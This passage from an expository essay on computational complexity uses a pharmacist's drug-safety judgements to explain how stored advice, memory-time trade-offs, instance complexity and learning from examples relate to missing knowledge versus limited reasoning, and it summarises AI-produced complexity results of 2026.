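The best-known estimate of how much human memory holds was made by the psychologist Thomas Landauer in 1986. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains his method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. In many of them, a second group took the test without having seen the material, to measure how many answers people could guess. The difference between the groups, converted into bits and divided by the study time, was about two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime this adds up to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits.

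A table for 30-bit questions needs 2³⁰ bits, or 1,073,741,824, which is close to Landauer's estimate. But 30 bits is less than four characters of ordinary computer text. A table for 40-bit questions, which are five characters long, needs 1,099,511,627,776 bits, about 1,100 times his estimate.

The estimate holds up fairly well as an order of magnitude. Two bits per second for sixteen waking hours a day over seventy years gives about 2.9 billion bits. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that Landauer's separate methods agreed, and that a later large study of picture memory fell within his range of 10 to 14 bits per picture. It also mentions a detailed published critique. Landauer titled his reply to his critics *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988), which describes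 what he thought he had measured.

Mollica and Piantadosi's own calculation covers only an adult's knowledge of English, which they estimate at 12.5 million bits, with a range from 0.8 to 41 million. Word meanings account for 12 million of these, at 300 bits for each of 40,000 words and phrases, while grammar accounts for about 700 bits.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that typists, memory champions and players of fast video games all process information at roughly 10 bits per second. Someone who memorised at that rate day and night for 100 years would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits.

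Counting synapses, the connections between nerve cells, gives much higher figures. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) examined rat brain tissue for pairs of synapses that link the same two cells and so have the same history of activity. The synapses in each pair were nearly equal in size. From the small differences between them, the researchers calculated that a synapse can have at least 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits. Zheng and Meister multiply 5 bits by 10¹⁴ synapses to get 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, which they call a vast overestimate of what a brain stores, because not every combination of connections would make a working brain.

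| Estimate | Bits | Longest questions with a complete answer table |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 1.25 × 10⁷ | 23 bits |
| Lifetime memory (Landauer, 1986) | about 10⁹ | about 30 bits |
| 100 years of nonstop memorising (Zheng and Meister) | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 34 bits |
| All synapses (Zheng and Meister) | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 48 bits |

The estimates of total memory differ by a factor of 500,000, but the last column ranges only from about 30 bits to 48, or from four characters to six. A 1,000-fold error in S changes the question length by ten bits, so the exact capacity of human memory hardly matters here. Nobody answers ordinary questions from a complete table, so an evaluator's knowledge has to consist of rules, or of answers to a tiny fraction of the possible questions.

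For other purposes, the figure needs more care. Landauer's tests counted even a vague memory if it helped someone choose the right option, but such a memory may be useless to a pharmacist who has to recall an enzyme without being shown its name. Landauer's total also includes memories of faces and tunes. If pharmacology took up as much memory as English does, the pharmacist's relevant S would be around 10⁷ bits, but that is only a guess.

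Books raise S, but T limits how much of them she can use. Zheng and Meister put reading speed at 28 to 45 bits per second and English at about one bit of information per character. A million bits of advice, stored at eight bits per character, is 125,000 characters, which would take her 46 to 74 minutes to read. If she has only five minutes, she needs a good index to find the relevant passages.

A drawback of counting is that theorems about P and P/poly don't apply to particular values of S and T. The values also depend on the machine that runs the string. Ko and colleagues show that a suitable universal machine can replace any other with a constant number of extra bits and a modest increase in time. A constant of a few thousand bits is negligible compared with 10⁹ bits, but not compared with a single fact, which may take only a few hundred.

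### Measuring what one question requires

An evaluator often has just one yes-or-no question to answer, and it would be useful to know how much background knowledge she needs for that question alone. The length of the shortest program that answers it correctly doesn't measure this, because either a program that always says yes or one that always says no will be correct, and both are very short.

Ko and colleagues solved this by allowing programs to answer "don't know" but never to give a wrong answer. The instance complexity of a question x for a problem A under a time limit t, written icᵗ(x : A), is the length of the shortest program that answers x correctly, gives no wrong answer on any other input and stays within the time limit on all inputs. For the pharmacist, such a program might answer "unsafe" whenever a question combines this antibiotic with this blood thinner, and "don't know"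 otherwise. Unlike an advice string, it can cover a single subject, in this case questions of every length that mention the two drugs, without also covering eye drops.

The measure is never much larger than the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of the shortest program that prints x, because a program given slightly more time can store that shortest program together with the answer for x, and output "don't know" on every other input.

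Ko and colleagues prove that a problem is in P exactly when, for some polynomial time limit, a single constant c bounds the instance complexity of all its questions. If the problem is in P, one program answers every question. Conversely, if such a c exists, there are only finitely many programs of at most c bits, so a single program can run in turn those that keep to the time limit and never err on the problem, and return the first definite answer.

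This strengthens the argument about the fixed evaluator. Suppose the pharmacist may call a different specialist for each question, and somebody always tells her which one. The problem is still in P, as long as no specialist needs more than c bits.

If the required program length grows at most logarithmically with the question length, the problem is in P/poly. For example, with 1,000-bit questions and a limit of 2 log₂ n, programs have at most about 20 bits. There are only around two million such programs, so an advice string can list all the reliable ones. But if P and NP differ, then for every such logarithmic limit, infinitely many formulas require longer programs to decide their satisfiability.

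Polynomial advice can also contain facts that require a long program even for a single question. Suppose exactly one patient file of each length describes a fatal combination, and these files follow no pattern. An n-bit advice string that names the fatal file is enough to answer every question of length n. But for large enough n, a program that recognises that file must be longer than n − 2 log₂ n bits (about 980 bits at n = 1,000), so the evaluator can do little better than memorise the file.

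Ko and colleagues conjectured that every problem too hard for a given time limit has infinitely many questions for which no method does substantially better than storing the question with its answer. They proved versions of this for problems at least as hard as everything solvable in exponential time. *Random Strings Make Hard Instances* (Buhrman and Orponen, 1996) shows that the hardest problems within exponential time have exponentially many of these questions. According to *Hard Instances of Hard Problems* (Lutz, Mhetre and Srinivasan), nearly every question in nearly every exponential-time problem is about as hard as it can be. However, the conjecture fails in general. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets* (Kummer, 1994) constructs an undecidable problem whose instance complexity is only logarithmic in the Kolmogorov complexity. *Formal Framework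 for Quantum Advantage* (2025) develops a quantum version of instance complexity as a basis for studying trial-and-error quantum algorithms.

The exponential-time results suggest that whether an evaluator's failure looks like missing knowledge or limited reasoning depends on the time limit T. If T is polynomial, she can answer the hardest of these questions only if she has more or less memorised the answers, so her failure looks like missing knowledge. If T is exponential, one short program answers them all, so the same failure looks like limited reasoning.

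In practice, the measure is hard to apply. Ko and colleagues suspected that no program can compute it, and their computable approximation needs exponential time. The measure also can't represent false beliefs, because one wrong answer on any input disqualifies a program. The definition applies to a pharmacist who knows about the enzyme but is mistaken about eye drops only after her reliable beliefs are separated from her unreliable ones, and she may not know which are which.

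## Working out how much reasoning stored knowledge can replace

The pharmacist cannot finish the derivation for eleven medicines in five minutes, but she would not need to if she had memorised the result, so her failure would count as missing knowledge. If memory could always replace reasoning in this way, her two kinds of failure would not have separate causes. We therefore need to know how much she would have to memorise to replace a given amount of reasoning.

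Suppose she memorises one bit, safe or unsafe, for every combination of a given size from the catalogue of 1,024 drugs. Pairs take 523,776 bits. Triples take 178,433,024, which is still below Landauer's estimate of 10⁹ bits for a lifetime's memory. Sets of four take about 4.6 × 10¹⁰, more than someone could memorise in 100 years without sleep at the rate Zheng and Meister give, and sets of eleven take about 3 × 10²⁵. So memorised answers could in principle replace her reasoning about three drugs at a time, but not about eleven.

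### Answer tables and the counting bound

With 2ⁿ bits of advice, the machine can look up the answer to every n-bit question, so longer advice adds nothing. (The machine has to be able to jump to a position, as a person does with an alphabetical index, because reading the table from the beginning would take up to 2ⁿ steps.)

Most problems need advice of almost this length. For a fixed program M and question length n, each advice string makes M produce one complete set of answers to the 2ⁿ questions, so strings of length a can produce at most 2ᵃ of the 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets. For 20-bit questions the table has 1,048,576 bits, and advice ten bits shorter is enough for at most one problem in 1,024.

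This argument holds however long M runs. For nearly all problems, an evaluator who lacks ten bits of the table cannot make up for them with a century of thought, because the answers follow no pattern she could reason from.

Bun gives the same argument for circuits, whose size limits both stored bits and computing steps. Nearly every problem on n-bit inputs needs a circuit of at least 2ⁿ/(5n) nodes, which is about seven million for 30-bit questions. Every problem can be solved by a circuit of roughly 2ⁿ/n nodes, so the smallest circuit for a typical problem is only about n times smaller than the table.

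Real evaluators face problems with more structure than typical ones. Pharmacists reliably answer questions far too long for a complete table of answers, so those questions must have patterns that a short description captures. Many drug interactions, for example, follow from which enzymes each drug blocks and which enzymes clear it. The counting argument gives no information about such problems. As Arora and Barak point out, it doesn't identify any explicit problem, such as one in NP, that needs large circuits.

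### Replacing coin flips with advice

Some evaluators make random choices. BPP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time machine can decide using coin flips, with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input. Leonard Adleman proved in 1978 that advice can always replace the coin flips, so BPP is contained in P/poly.

The first step is to make the machine much more reliable. Suppose it errs on one run in three and the questions are 100 bits long. If it runs 1,261 times, with fresh coin flips each time, and takes the majority verdict, the chance of a wrong verdict is below 2⁻¹⁰¹, by a standard bound on majorities.

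The coin flips for all 1,261 runs form one long string r. There are 2¹⁰⁰ questions of this length, and a random r fails on any given one with probability below 2⁻¹⁰¹, so the probability that it fails on at least one is below 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰¹ = 1/2. More than half of all strings r therefore produce the right answer to every question of this length, and any of them can serve as the advice. If one run uses 200 coin flips, the advice has 252,200 bits. For longer questions, the number of runs grows in proportion to the length n, so the advice and the running time both stay polynomial.

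Checking 60 random entries will usually catch a record in which 5% of the entries are false. Adleman's theorem doesn't let an evaluator replace those random checks with 60 fixed positions, which would miss every record whose errors all lie elsewhere. To apply his argument to a record of n yes/no entries, she would have to reduce the chance of error to below 2⁻ⁿ. That takes about 13.5 random checks per entry, so reading the whole record would be less work.

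It is also unclear whether the advice in Adleman's theorem does anything that reasoning could not. Most complexity theorists expect that P = BPP, in which case an ordinary program needs neither the coins nor the stored string. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that coins add nothing to a machine with very little memory, growing only with the logarithm of n (Computational Complexity, *Open No More*, 2026). According to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), the company then released a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The October results did not include a proof that P = BPP. 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson remarked on its absence and thought it was clearly not for lack of trying.

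### Checking a circuit by making it produce an assignment

Search, as in satisfiability, is much harder to replace with advice than random coin flips are. The main evidence that polynomial-length advice cannot replace search is Karp and Lipton's theorem about the collapse of the polynomial hierarchy.

The proof starts by turning a circuit that only decides whether a formula is satisfiable into one that finds a satisfying assignment. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes describe the method, which fixes one variable at a time and uses the circuit to check whether the remaining formula is satisfiable. For example, in the formula (x OR y) AND (NOT x OR z) AND NOT z, setting x to true leaves z AND NOT z, which is unsatisfiable, so x has to be false. Setting y to true then leaves NOT z, which is satisfiable, so y can be true. Setting z to true makes the formula false, so z has to be false. These three checks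 produce a complete assignment, and substituting it into the formula confirms that it works.

This also gives a check on circuits that nobody has reason to trust. A faulty circuit might report that an unsatisfiable formula is satisfiable. The procedure would still end with some assignment, but the formula would come out false under it. A circuit used in this way can therefore never get an unsatisfiable formula accepted, and its only possible error is to miss an assignment that exists. (This will matter when an AI system writes the advice.)

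The second level of the hierarchy concerns statements with two quantifiers. For example, a hospital may want to know whether, for every set of over-the-counter remedies a patient might add, there is a dosing schedule that keeps the prescription safe. If u is the set of remedies, v is the schedule, and the formula φ(u, v) is true when the combination is safe, the statement is "for all u there is a v such that φ(u, v)". The schedule can depend on the remedies, so with 20 possible remedies a full proof might have to list 1,048,576 schedules, one for each set.

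Now suppose that satisfiability has polynomial-size circuits. The hospital can settle its question with a game:

1. A proposer writes down a circuit C that is supposed to find satisfying assignments.
2. An opponent, who has seen C, picks any set of remedies a.
3. The referee substitutes a for u in φ, which leaves a formula about the schedule alone, and runs C on it to get a schedule b.
4. The referee checks whether φ(a, b) is true. If it is, the proposer wins.

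If the hospital's statement is true, the proposer can write down a correct circuit, which finds a safe schedule for any set of remedies the opponent picks. If the statement is false, the opponent can pick a set of remedies that has no safe schedule, so every circuit fails. The statement is therefore true exactly when there is a C such that for all a, φ(a, C(φ with a substituted)) holds. The circuit is short enough to write down, and the referee's work takes polynomial time.

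The quantifiers have switched from "for all, there is" to "there is, for all", which is possible because the formulas for different choices of a all have the same length. One circuit, or one advice string, therefore works for every a, whereas a witness would have to change with a.

The higher levels then collapse too. A statement at the third level has the form "there is, for all, there is". Reversing the last two quantifiers gives "there is, there is, for all". The first two then merge into one, which leaves a statement at the second level. The same step removes each higher level in turn.

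A companion theorem, which Arora and Barak attribute to Albert Meyer, further limits what advice can do. It shows that if every problem solvable in exponential time had polynomial-size circuits, all of those problems would lie in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. If P = NP as well, the whole hierarchy would equal P, and every exponential-time problem would have a polynomial-time algorithm, which has been proved impossible. So if P = NP, polynomial advice cannot replace all exponentially long reasoning. If P ≠ NP, Karp and Lipton's theorem is evidence that it cannot even replace search.

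The MIT notes show, without any assumption, that for every fixed power k, the third level of the hierarchy contains a problem with no circuits of size nᵏ. The proof is another counting argument, this time over answer tables in which only the first nᵏ⁺¹ entries can be yes. For 1,000-bit questions and k = 2, there are 2 to the power 10⁹ such tables. A circuit with a million nodes takes about 50 million bits to describe, so there are far fewer circuits than tables, and some table has no circuit of that size. The problem uses the first table without one in dictionary order, which three quantifiers can single out. So whatever fixed power limits the size of an evaluator's circuits, some precisely defined problem needs larger ones. This doesn't put the third level outside P/poly, because a larger power k might suffice for each of these problems.

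### What the proofs of 2026 settled

AI systems proved so many results in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026 that older statements about which problems are open are unreliable. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, when Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". So nobody had by then published a proof that NP is not contained in P/poly, or that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, since either would imply P ≠ NP.

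The closest result so far concerns circuits that only add and multiply. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in the 1970s. The result concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square table. If the entry in row i and column j is 1 when nurse i can work shift j and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to give each nurse one shift and fill every shift. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit computing the permanent of an n × n table must have size at least 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3), for some constant c. This bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but it grows slowly. With c = 1, it equals n² at n = 256 and n³ at n of about 134 million.

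This is relevant to advice because the circuit for each n can be entirely different and can have any constants built in. No polynomial amount of stored knowledge makes the permanent easy to compute for machines that can only add and multiply.

The same post explains why the proof doesn't carry over to ordinary circuits, which may be much stronger because they can work on individual bits. Even the direct counterpart of VP ≠ VNP for ordinary circuits would be weaker than "NP lies outside P/poly".

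The known lower bounds on the size of ordinary circuits are tiny. In 2006, the best bound Arora and Barak could report for a problem in NP was 5n. In November 2026, a paper by an OpenAI model raised the bound above every constant multiple of n for deciding whether all the entries in a list differ. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the company hadn't noticed the result, and that the outside researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found it in a paper about matrix multiplication.

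Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) proved in Lean the missing connection to ordinary circuits. The lower bound on circuit size is n times a small power of log n, which the proof does not specify. Proving that a problem is outside P/poly would require a bound larger than every fixed power of n.

Another result of the autumn showed that satisfiability needs less reasoning than experts had assumed. The exponential-time hypothesis was that 3-SAT, satisfiability with three variables per clause, takes time 2 to the power cn for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October with an algorithm that uses no advice. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the exponent is now of order n log log n / √log n. If the hidden constant is 1, this falls to half of n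 only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, so the discovery doesn't help with real formulas. It also gives nothing new for many other problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities.

Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP and expect search to be hard for any uniform program, but they read these results differently when judging how soon a proof will come. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%, after lowering it from 97% to 95% when the exponential-time hypothesis fell. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". Fortnow sees no workable approach to proving it. The claim that search stays hard even with advice is stronger, and it rests on the further belief that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse.

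### Trading memory for steps at a fixed size

None of these theorems shows how much computing time stored knowledge saves a single evaluator with a fixed memory and a deadline. Cryptographers have worked out such savings, because an attacker also has to decide how much to store. Martin Hellman described a time-memory trade-off for breaking ciphers in 1980, and its simplest case is inverting a permutation.

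Suppose a hospital's software turns each 12-digit record number x into a 12-digit code f(x), and no two records share a code. There are N = 10¹² record numbers and N codes. A pharmacist has a code y and needs the matching record number. Her computer can calculate f in one step but has no direct way to run it backwards.

Without stored data, the computer can start at y and apply f repeatedly. Because f is a permutation, the sequence eventually returns to y, and the number just before the return is the record she wants. This can take 10¹² steps. With a complete table of codes and records, the computer needs only one lookup, but the table has 10¹² entries.

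There is also a middle way. Before any question arrives, someone follows f through all the numbers once and marks every millionth one. For each marked number, the computer stores the number itself and the marked number before it, which makes about 10⁶ stored points. To invert y, the computer steps forward from y until it meets a marked number, jumps back to the marked number before it, and steps forward again until the next step would give y. It has then reached the record. The two walks together cover one gap between marked numbers, so they take about a million steps. (A loop shorter than a million steps needs no marks, because the computer can go all the way round it.)

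The same method works with other spacings. In the table below, each stored point takes 80 bits, and the computer performs a million steps per second.

| Stored points | Memory | Steps per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10¹² | 11.6 days |
| 10³ | 80,000 bits | 10⁹ | 17 minutes |
| 10⁶ | 8 × 10⁷ bits (10 megabytes) | 10⁶ | 1 second |
| 10⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁰ bits (10 gigabytes) | 10³ | 1 millisecond |

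If S is the number of stored points and T the number of steps, S times T is about N in every row that uses storage. This ignores logarithmic factors, such as the roughly 20 comparisons needed to look up a number in a sorted list of a million. Andrew Yao proved in 1990 that no method does much better if the computer can evaluate f but cannot examine how it works. The tradeoff is worse when different inputs can give the same output, because the walks can then merge. For such a function, Hellman's method needs about 10⁸ stored points and 10⁸ steps.

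At this size, ten megabytes of stored data cut a wait of almost twelve days to one second, which could determine whether the pharmacist can do her job. The gain is small in terms of P/poly, because a code of n bits has N = 2ⁿ possible values and polynomially many stored points reduce 2ⁿ steps only by a polynomial factor. With 100-bit codes and n² stored points, the computer still needs about 10²⁶ steps. This agrees with Karp and Lipton's theorem, since inverting f is a search problem whose answers are easy to check. Because they are easy to check, an AI system could save the pharmacist the whole search by supplying the record number as a witness, which she can test with one application of f.

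The trade-off makes some failures impossible to classify. Suppose her computer has 1,000 stored points and one second for each question. It will usually fail, but a thousandfold increase in either memory or time would fix this. Calling the failure "missing knowledge" or "limited reasoning" only reflects which remedy the modeller has in mind.

The antibiotic is different, because extra time cannot replace a fact that nothing she knows implies.

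## Identifying where the advice came from: facts, stored computation or examples

The definition of P/poly ignores this difference. Advice can be a record of something nobody could have predicted or the result of a calculation nobody has time to repeat. To model an evaluator's knowledge as advice, we have to ask where the advice string came from and whether she could ever have had it.

### Three files of 1,000 bits

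Suppose a hospital has three files of exactly 1,000 bits each, and the pharmacist needs them for three different problems.

The trial list comes from a study of a new drug. For each of 1,000 patients, the researchers flipped a coin to choose between the drug and a placebo, and bit i records the result for patient i.

The hospital software from Hellman's trade-off turns each 12-digit record number into a 12-digit code. Bit i of the parity table is 1 if the record number with code i is odd. Anyone with the coding function f can rebuild the table by running f on all 10¹² record numbers and noting which ones produce the codes 1 to 1,000. At a million steps per second, this takes 11.6 days.

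The example sheet contains 40 questions about drug interactions, with correct answers. Each question names two drugs from a catalogue of 4,096, which takes 24 bits, and the answer takes one more bit to record whether the combination is safe.

In the advice model, a pharmacist without one of these files lacks 1,000 bits, whichever file it is. An overseer who wanted to help her would treat the three cases differently. Only a copy can replace the trial list, but a computer could recompute the parity table in twelve days. For the example sheet, the overseer would first have to find out why she gets those pairs of drugs wrong.

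### Measuring information and stored work

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, distinguishes the trial list from the parity table. There are fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ programs shorter than 980 bits, so fewer than one in a million possible trial lists has a program that short. But a 500-bit program can print the parity table if the code for f takes 400 bits and the loop that runs it takes another 100. A table with a million entries would need only a few more bits.

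This measure ignores how long the short program runs. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which includes the running time. The depth of a string is the running time of the fastest program that prints it and is at most s bits longer than the shortest program that does, where s is a small allowance such as 50 bits.

The trial list is shallow, because a program that contains the list is about as short as any other and finishes at once. A row of 1,000 zeros is shallow too. A program that contains the parity table is fast, but it is roughly 500 bits longer than the shortest one, so it exceeds the allowance. If f has no shortcut, the programs within the allowance need about 10¹² steps, so the table is deep.

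| File | Shortest program | Time to print the file from a program about that short | What could replace the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial list | About 1,000 bits | Almost none | A copy |
| Parity table | About 500 bits | 11.6 days | The function f and 11.6 days of computing |
| Example sheet, random questions | At least about 960 bits | Depends on how the answers arise | More facts or more time, depending on what she already knows |

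The example sheet shows a weakness of counting bits this way. If someone picked the 40 questions at random, 960 of the bits only specify which questions were picked, and just the 40 answers contain information about drug safety. Those answers save the pharmacist some reasoning if they follow from enzyme rules she has learnt, but they give her up to 40 bits of fact if they come from laboratory tests she has never seen.

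The coin flips in Adleman's theorem are misleading in a similar way. A typical advice string of this kind is 252,200 bits long for 100-bit questions and can't be compressed. But more than half of all strings of that length would work, and a short program could find one by trying them in order and testing each on every question. The simplest string that works determines how much information a problem requires, so this problem requires very little, even though the string actually used may contain a lot. The trial list has no such substitute, because anyone with correct advice for that problem, in any form, could use it to print all 1,000 coin flips.

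Most of the advice about the halting problem is stored computation, even though no program can supply that advice for every length. Suppose the string records which of the first 1,000 programs halt. If someone told the pharmacist only how many of them halt, which takes ten bits, she could run all 1,000 side by side until that many had stopped, and she would then know that the rest never will. The count is a fact that no general method can supply. The other 990 bits store the results of computation she could do herself once she had the count, although no computable formula bounds how long it would take as the list of programs grows.

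Nonuniform advice mixes facts with stored reasoning, and P/poly limits only its total length. The distinction between uniform and nonuniform computation therefore doesn't match the distinction between limited reasoning and missing knowledge.

An overseer usually can't tell the parity table from the trial list by examining the string, so she has to know how it was produced. No program computes Kolmogorov complexity in general, and if f is a good cipher, the parity table will pass every quick test for randomness and look just like the trial list.

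### Advice that a stronger machine could have computed

Marshall, Gyurik and Dunjko (2024), in *On Bounded Advice Classes*, include what produces the advice in the definition. They observe that theorists often use advice to model preparation that takes a lot of computation followed by use that takes little, as when a long training run produces the weights of a machine-learning model. Such preparation requires a powerful machine, but ordinary advice allows the machine to be infinitely powerful.

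Under this definition, a problem L has bounded advice from a class C if two polynomial-time machines, T and M, exist. T has an oracle for a problem in C and, given a string of n ones, outputs the advice string a_n. M has no oracle and uses a_n to decide every question of length n. The class of such problems is written P/poly^C. The oracle gives T extra power, while T's time limit keeps the advice short. As with ordinary advice, a_n depends only on the length n.

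The attack on Diffie–Hellman key exchange described earlier is real, and Marshall and colleagues cite it as a motivation. Its discoverers published it in 2015 under the name Logjam. It uses an algorithm called the number field sieve, as the MIT cryptography handout notes. The researchers needed about a week of computing on many processors to prepare for one 512-bit prime, and then about a minute to break each exchange that used it. They could therefore break 1,000 such exchanges in less than eight days. Repeating the preparation for each exchange would have taken about 19 years.

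A machine with the author's powers does not need bounded advice. Given a question of length n, it can run T to print a_n and then run M, so everything in P/poly^C also lies in P^C, the class of problems that a polynomial-time machine can decide with an oracle from C. An evaluator without bounded advice is missing reasoning that somebody else did beforehand. If a program can answer the queries put to the oracle, such advice also contains little information, because one fixed program prints every a_n from n. Beyond the length of that program, the advice for 1,000-bit questions contains about ten bits of information, however long the string is.

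The main theorem of Marshall and colleagues connects bounded advice with unary problems, which contain only rows of ones, like the recoded halting problem. It states that

P/poly^B = P^Un(P^B),

where Un(P^B) is the set of unary problems that a polynomial-time machine can decide with an oracle from B. In words, advice from an author with oracle B is worth exactly as much as an oracle for unary problems that this author could solve.

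Advice can be turned into a unary problem by giving each bit of each advice string its own row of ones. If a_n has n bits, the row of n² + m ones belongs to the problem when bit m of a_n is 1. No two bits share a row, because n² + n is less than (n + 1)². A machine with this oracle can rebuild the advice for 1,000-bit questions by asking about the rows from 1,000,001 to 1,001,000 ones. The author can decide the unary problem by running T and reading off one bit.

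For the other direction, take a machine that runs for at most p(n) steps and queries a unary oracle. It has no time to write a query longer than p(n), so it can make at most p(n) different queries. The author can put all the answers in one advice string of polynomial length.

The theorem helps to show when such advice is useful, meaning that it lets a polynomial-time machine decide problems outside P. The condition is that some unary problem lies within the author's powers but outside P. A row of ones contains no information except its length, and that length is a short number. For example, a million takes only 20 bits to write. Polynomial time for the row is therefore exponential time for the number, which is why the results involve exponential classes:

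- Advice from EXP, the problems decidable in exponential time, is always useful. The proof is unconditional.
- Advice from PSPACE is useful exactly when EXPSPACE differs from EXP, that is, when exponential memory allows more than exponential time does.
- Advice from NP is useful exactly when EXP^NP differs from EXP, that is, when an oracle for NP problems helps an exponential-time machine.

Marshall and colleagues state the last two conditions for EXP, which allows running times of 2 to the power of any polynomial in n, but the exact equivalences hold for the classes limited to time 2^(cn), for a constant c. This is because converting rows of ones into numbers turns polynomial time into time 2^(cn). A difference between the larger classes is still enough to make the advice useful, but it may not be necessary.

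The proof for EXP starts from a problem that can be solved in time 2^(n³) but not in time 2^(n²). Such a problem exists because a large enough increase in time allows more problems to be solved. Writing its inputs as strings of ones gives a problem outside P that takes about 2^((log n)³) steps, where n is now the number of ones. This is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential time, so an author with only modestly more computing time than the evaluator can already provide useful advice.

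However, an author who can solve problems that the user cannot may still be unable to write useful advice. If P = NP, an author with an NP oracle can do nothing that M could not do for itself, so a proof that such advice is useful would also prove that P ≠ NP. But P ≠ NP may not guarantee that the advice is useful, because it might be impossible to fit any of the work of solving hard NP problems into one string that serves every question of a given length.

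Marshall and colleagues restate a theorem about how hard it is to write a good manual when one exists. The theorem combines work by Bshouty and others with an observation by Köbler and Watanabe. For any problem A in P/poly, someone can write the manual if they can flip coins, ask for answers to A, and solve NP-type search problems about those answers. So if a short manual reproduces an expert's verdicts, someone could in principle find it by questioning the expert, but the search may take far too much computation in practice.

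### Labelled examples as advice

Evaluators also learn from worked cases. *Power of data in quantum machine learning* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021) defines a complexity class for this situation, BPP/samp. A problem L is in the class if it has two randomized polynomial-time machines, a sampler and a learner. The sampler produces questions of length n at random, each with its correct answer for L. The learner receives polynomially many of these examples and a new question of length n. It must answer correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every question of that length, not only on typical ones.

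Even one example can help a great deal. Suppose a problem asks whether a string has an even number of ones, but all the answers for strings of length n are reversed if the nth program doesn't halt. No program can decide this problem, but a learner given one example of each length can. If the example for length four is 1011 with the answer yes, the learner can count three ones and infer that the answers at this length are reversed. The example supplies only that one bit, and the learner can calculate every other answer of the same length.

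Huang and colleagues add that nobody can collect undecidable answers in practice. But an experiment can supply answers that would take an ordinary computer too long to calculate, because nature follows quantum mechanics. This also makes it less clear how to classify the pharmacist's missing fact. The antibiotic's effect on the liver enzyme presumably follows from the laws of physics and the structure of the two molecules. The laboratory result would be stored computation for someone with that information and enormous computing power, but it is a fact for the pharmacist because she couldn't derive it soon enough to matter to her patients. The coin flips in the trial are a fact for both of them.

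Advice in the form of examples is never more powerful than ordinary advice. Huang and colleagues adapted Adleman's argument to show that BPP/samp lies inside P/poly. For 1,000-bit questions, a majority vote over 18,000 independent sets of examples makes errors so rare that some fixed collection of example sets and coin flips gives the right answer to every such question. That collection can serve as the advice string.

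They left open whether examples are strictly weaker. Pérez-Guijarro (2024), in *On classical advice, sampling advise and complexity assumptions for learning separations*, proved that they are. The proof uses a problem like the one about fatal patient files, where the advice only has to name the one fatal file of each length. Suppose a learner receives a million examples of 1,000-bit files. Whatever sampler produces them, nearly all of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ files have a negligible chance of appearing. Take two of these rare files, j and k. The learner will almost certainly see the same examples, all marked "not fatal", whether j or k is the fatal one. Yet it would have to answer yes on file j if j is fatal and no if k is.

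This makes one learner fail with one sampler. To make every learner fail with every sampler, Pérez-Guijarro lists all combinations of learner, sampler and number of examples, and assigns each its own question length, at which the fatal file makes that combination fail. The list is infinite, but its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so every combination gets a length. The resulting problem is in P/poly but not in BPP/samp.

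So a pharmacist trained on past cases has difficulty with rare exceptions. A reference book can list the one fatal drug combination in a line, but she could see thousands of ordinary cases without encountering it.

The result depends on limiting the sampler to polynomial time. Pérez-Guijarro also proved that if any probability distribution is allowed, examples become exactly as powerful as ordinary advice, because the choice of questions can encode a message. For example, question i can appear twice as often when bit i of the message is 1 as when it is 0. A learner can then recover the message by counting how often each question appears, without looking at the answers. For a 1,000-bit message, the bound in the proof gives about 1.7 billion examples. So a modeller who represents experience as a set of examples has to specify how the questions were chosen, since the selection can contain knowledge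 missing from the answers.

Suppose the pharmacist has to work back from codes to record numbers, and a colleague gives her a million codes with their record numbers. These examples don't help, because she could have made such pairs herself by picking record numbers at random and running f forwards on each. Molteni, Marshall and Dunjko (2025), in *Quantum Machine Learning Advantages Beyond Hardness of Evaluation*, give the general principle that data a machine could have generated itself cannot make a hard problem easy for it. They also give evidence that data from quantum systems are different, since an ordinary computer cannot efficiently generate labelled examples for the functions they study unless every problem that quantum computers solve efficiently lies in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

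### Advice that exists but nobody has

The definition of P/poly requires only that a good advice string exist, but an evaluator can use only a string that somebody has found. Cryptographers have long argued over this difference because it affects what their proofs mean. They usually call a system secure if no algorithm within a certain resource limit breaks it with more than a certain probability. This definition counts the resources needed to run the algorithm but not those needed to find it.

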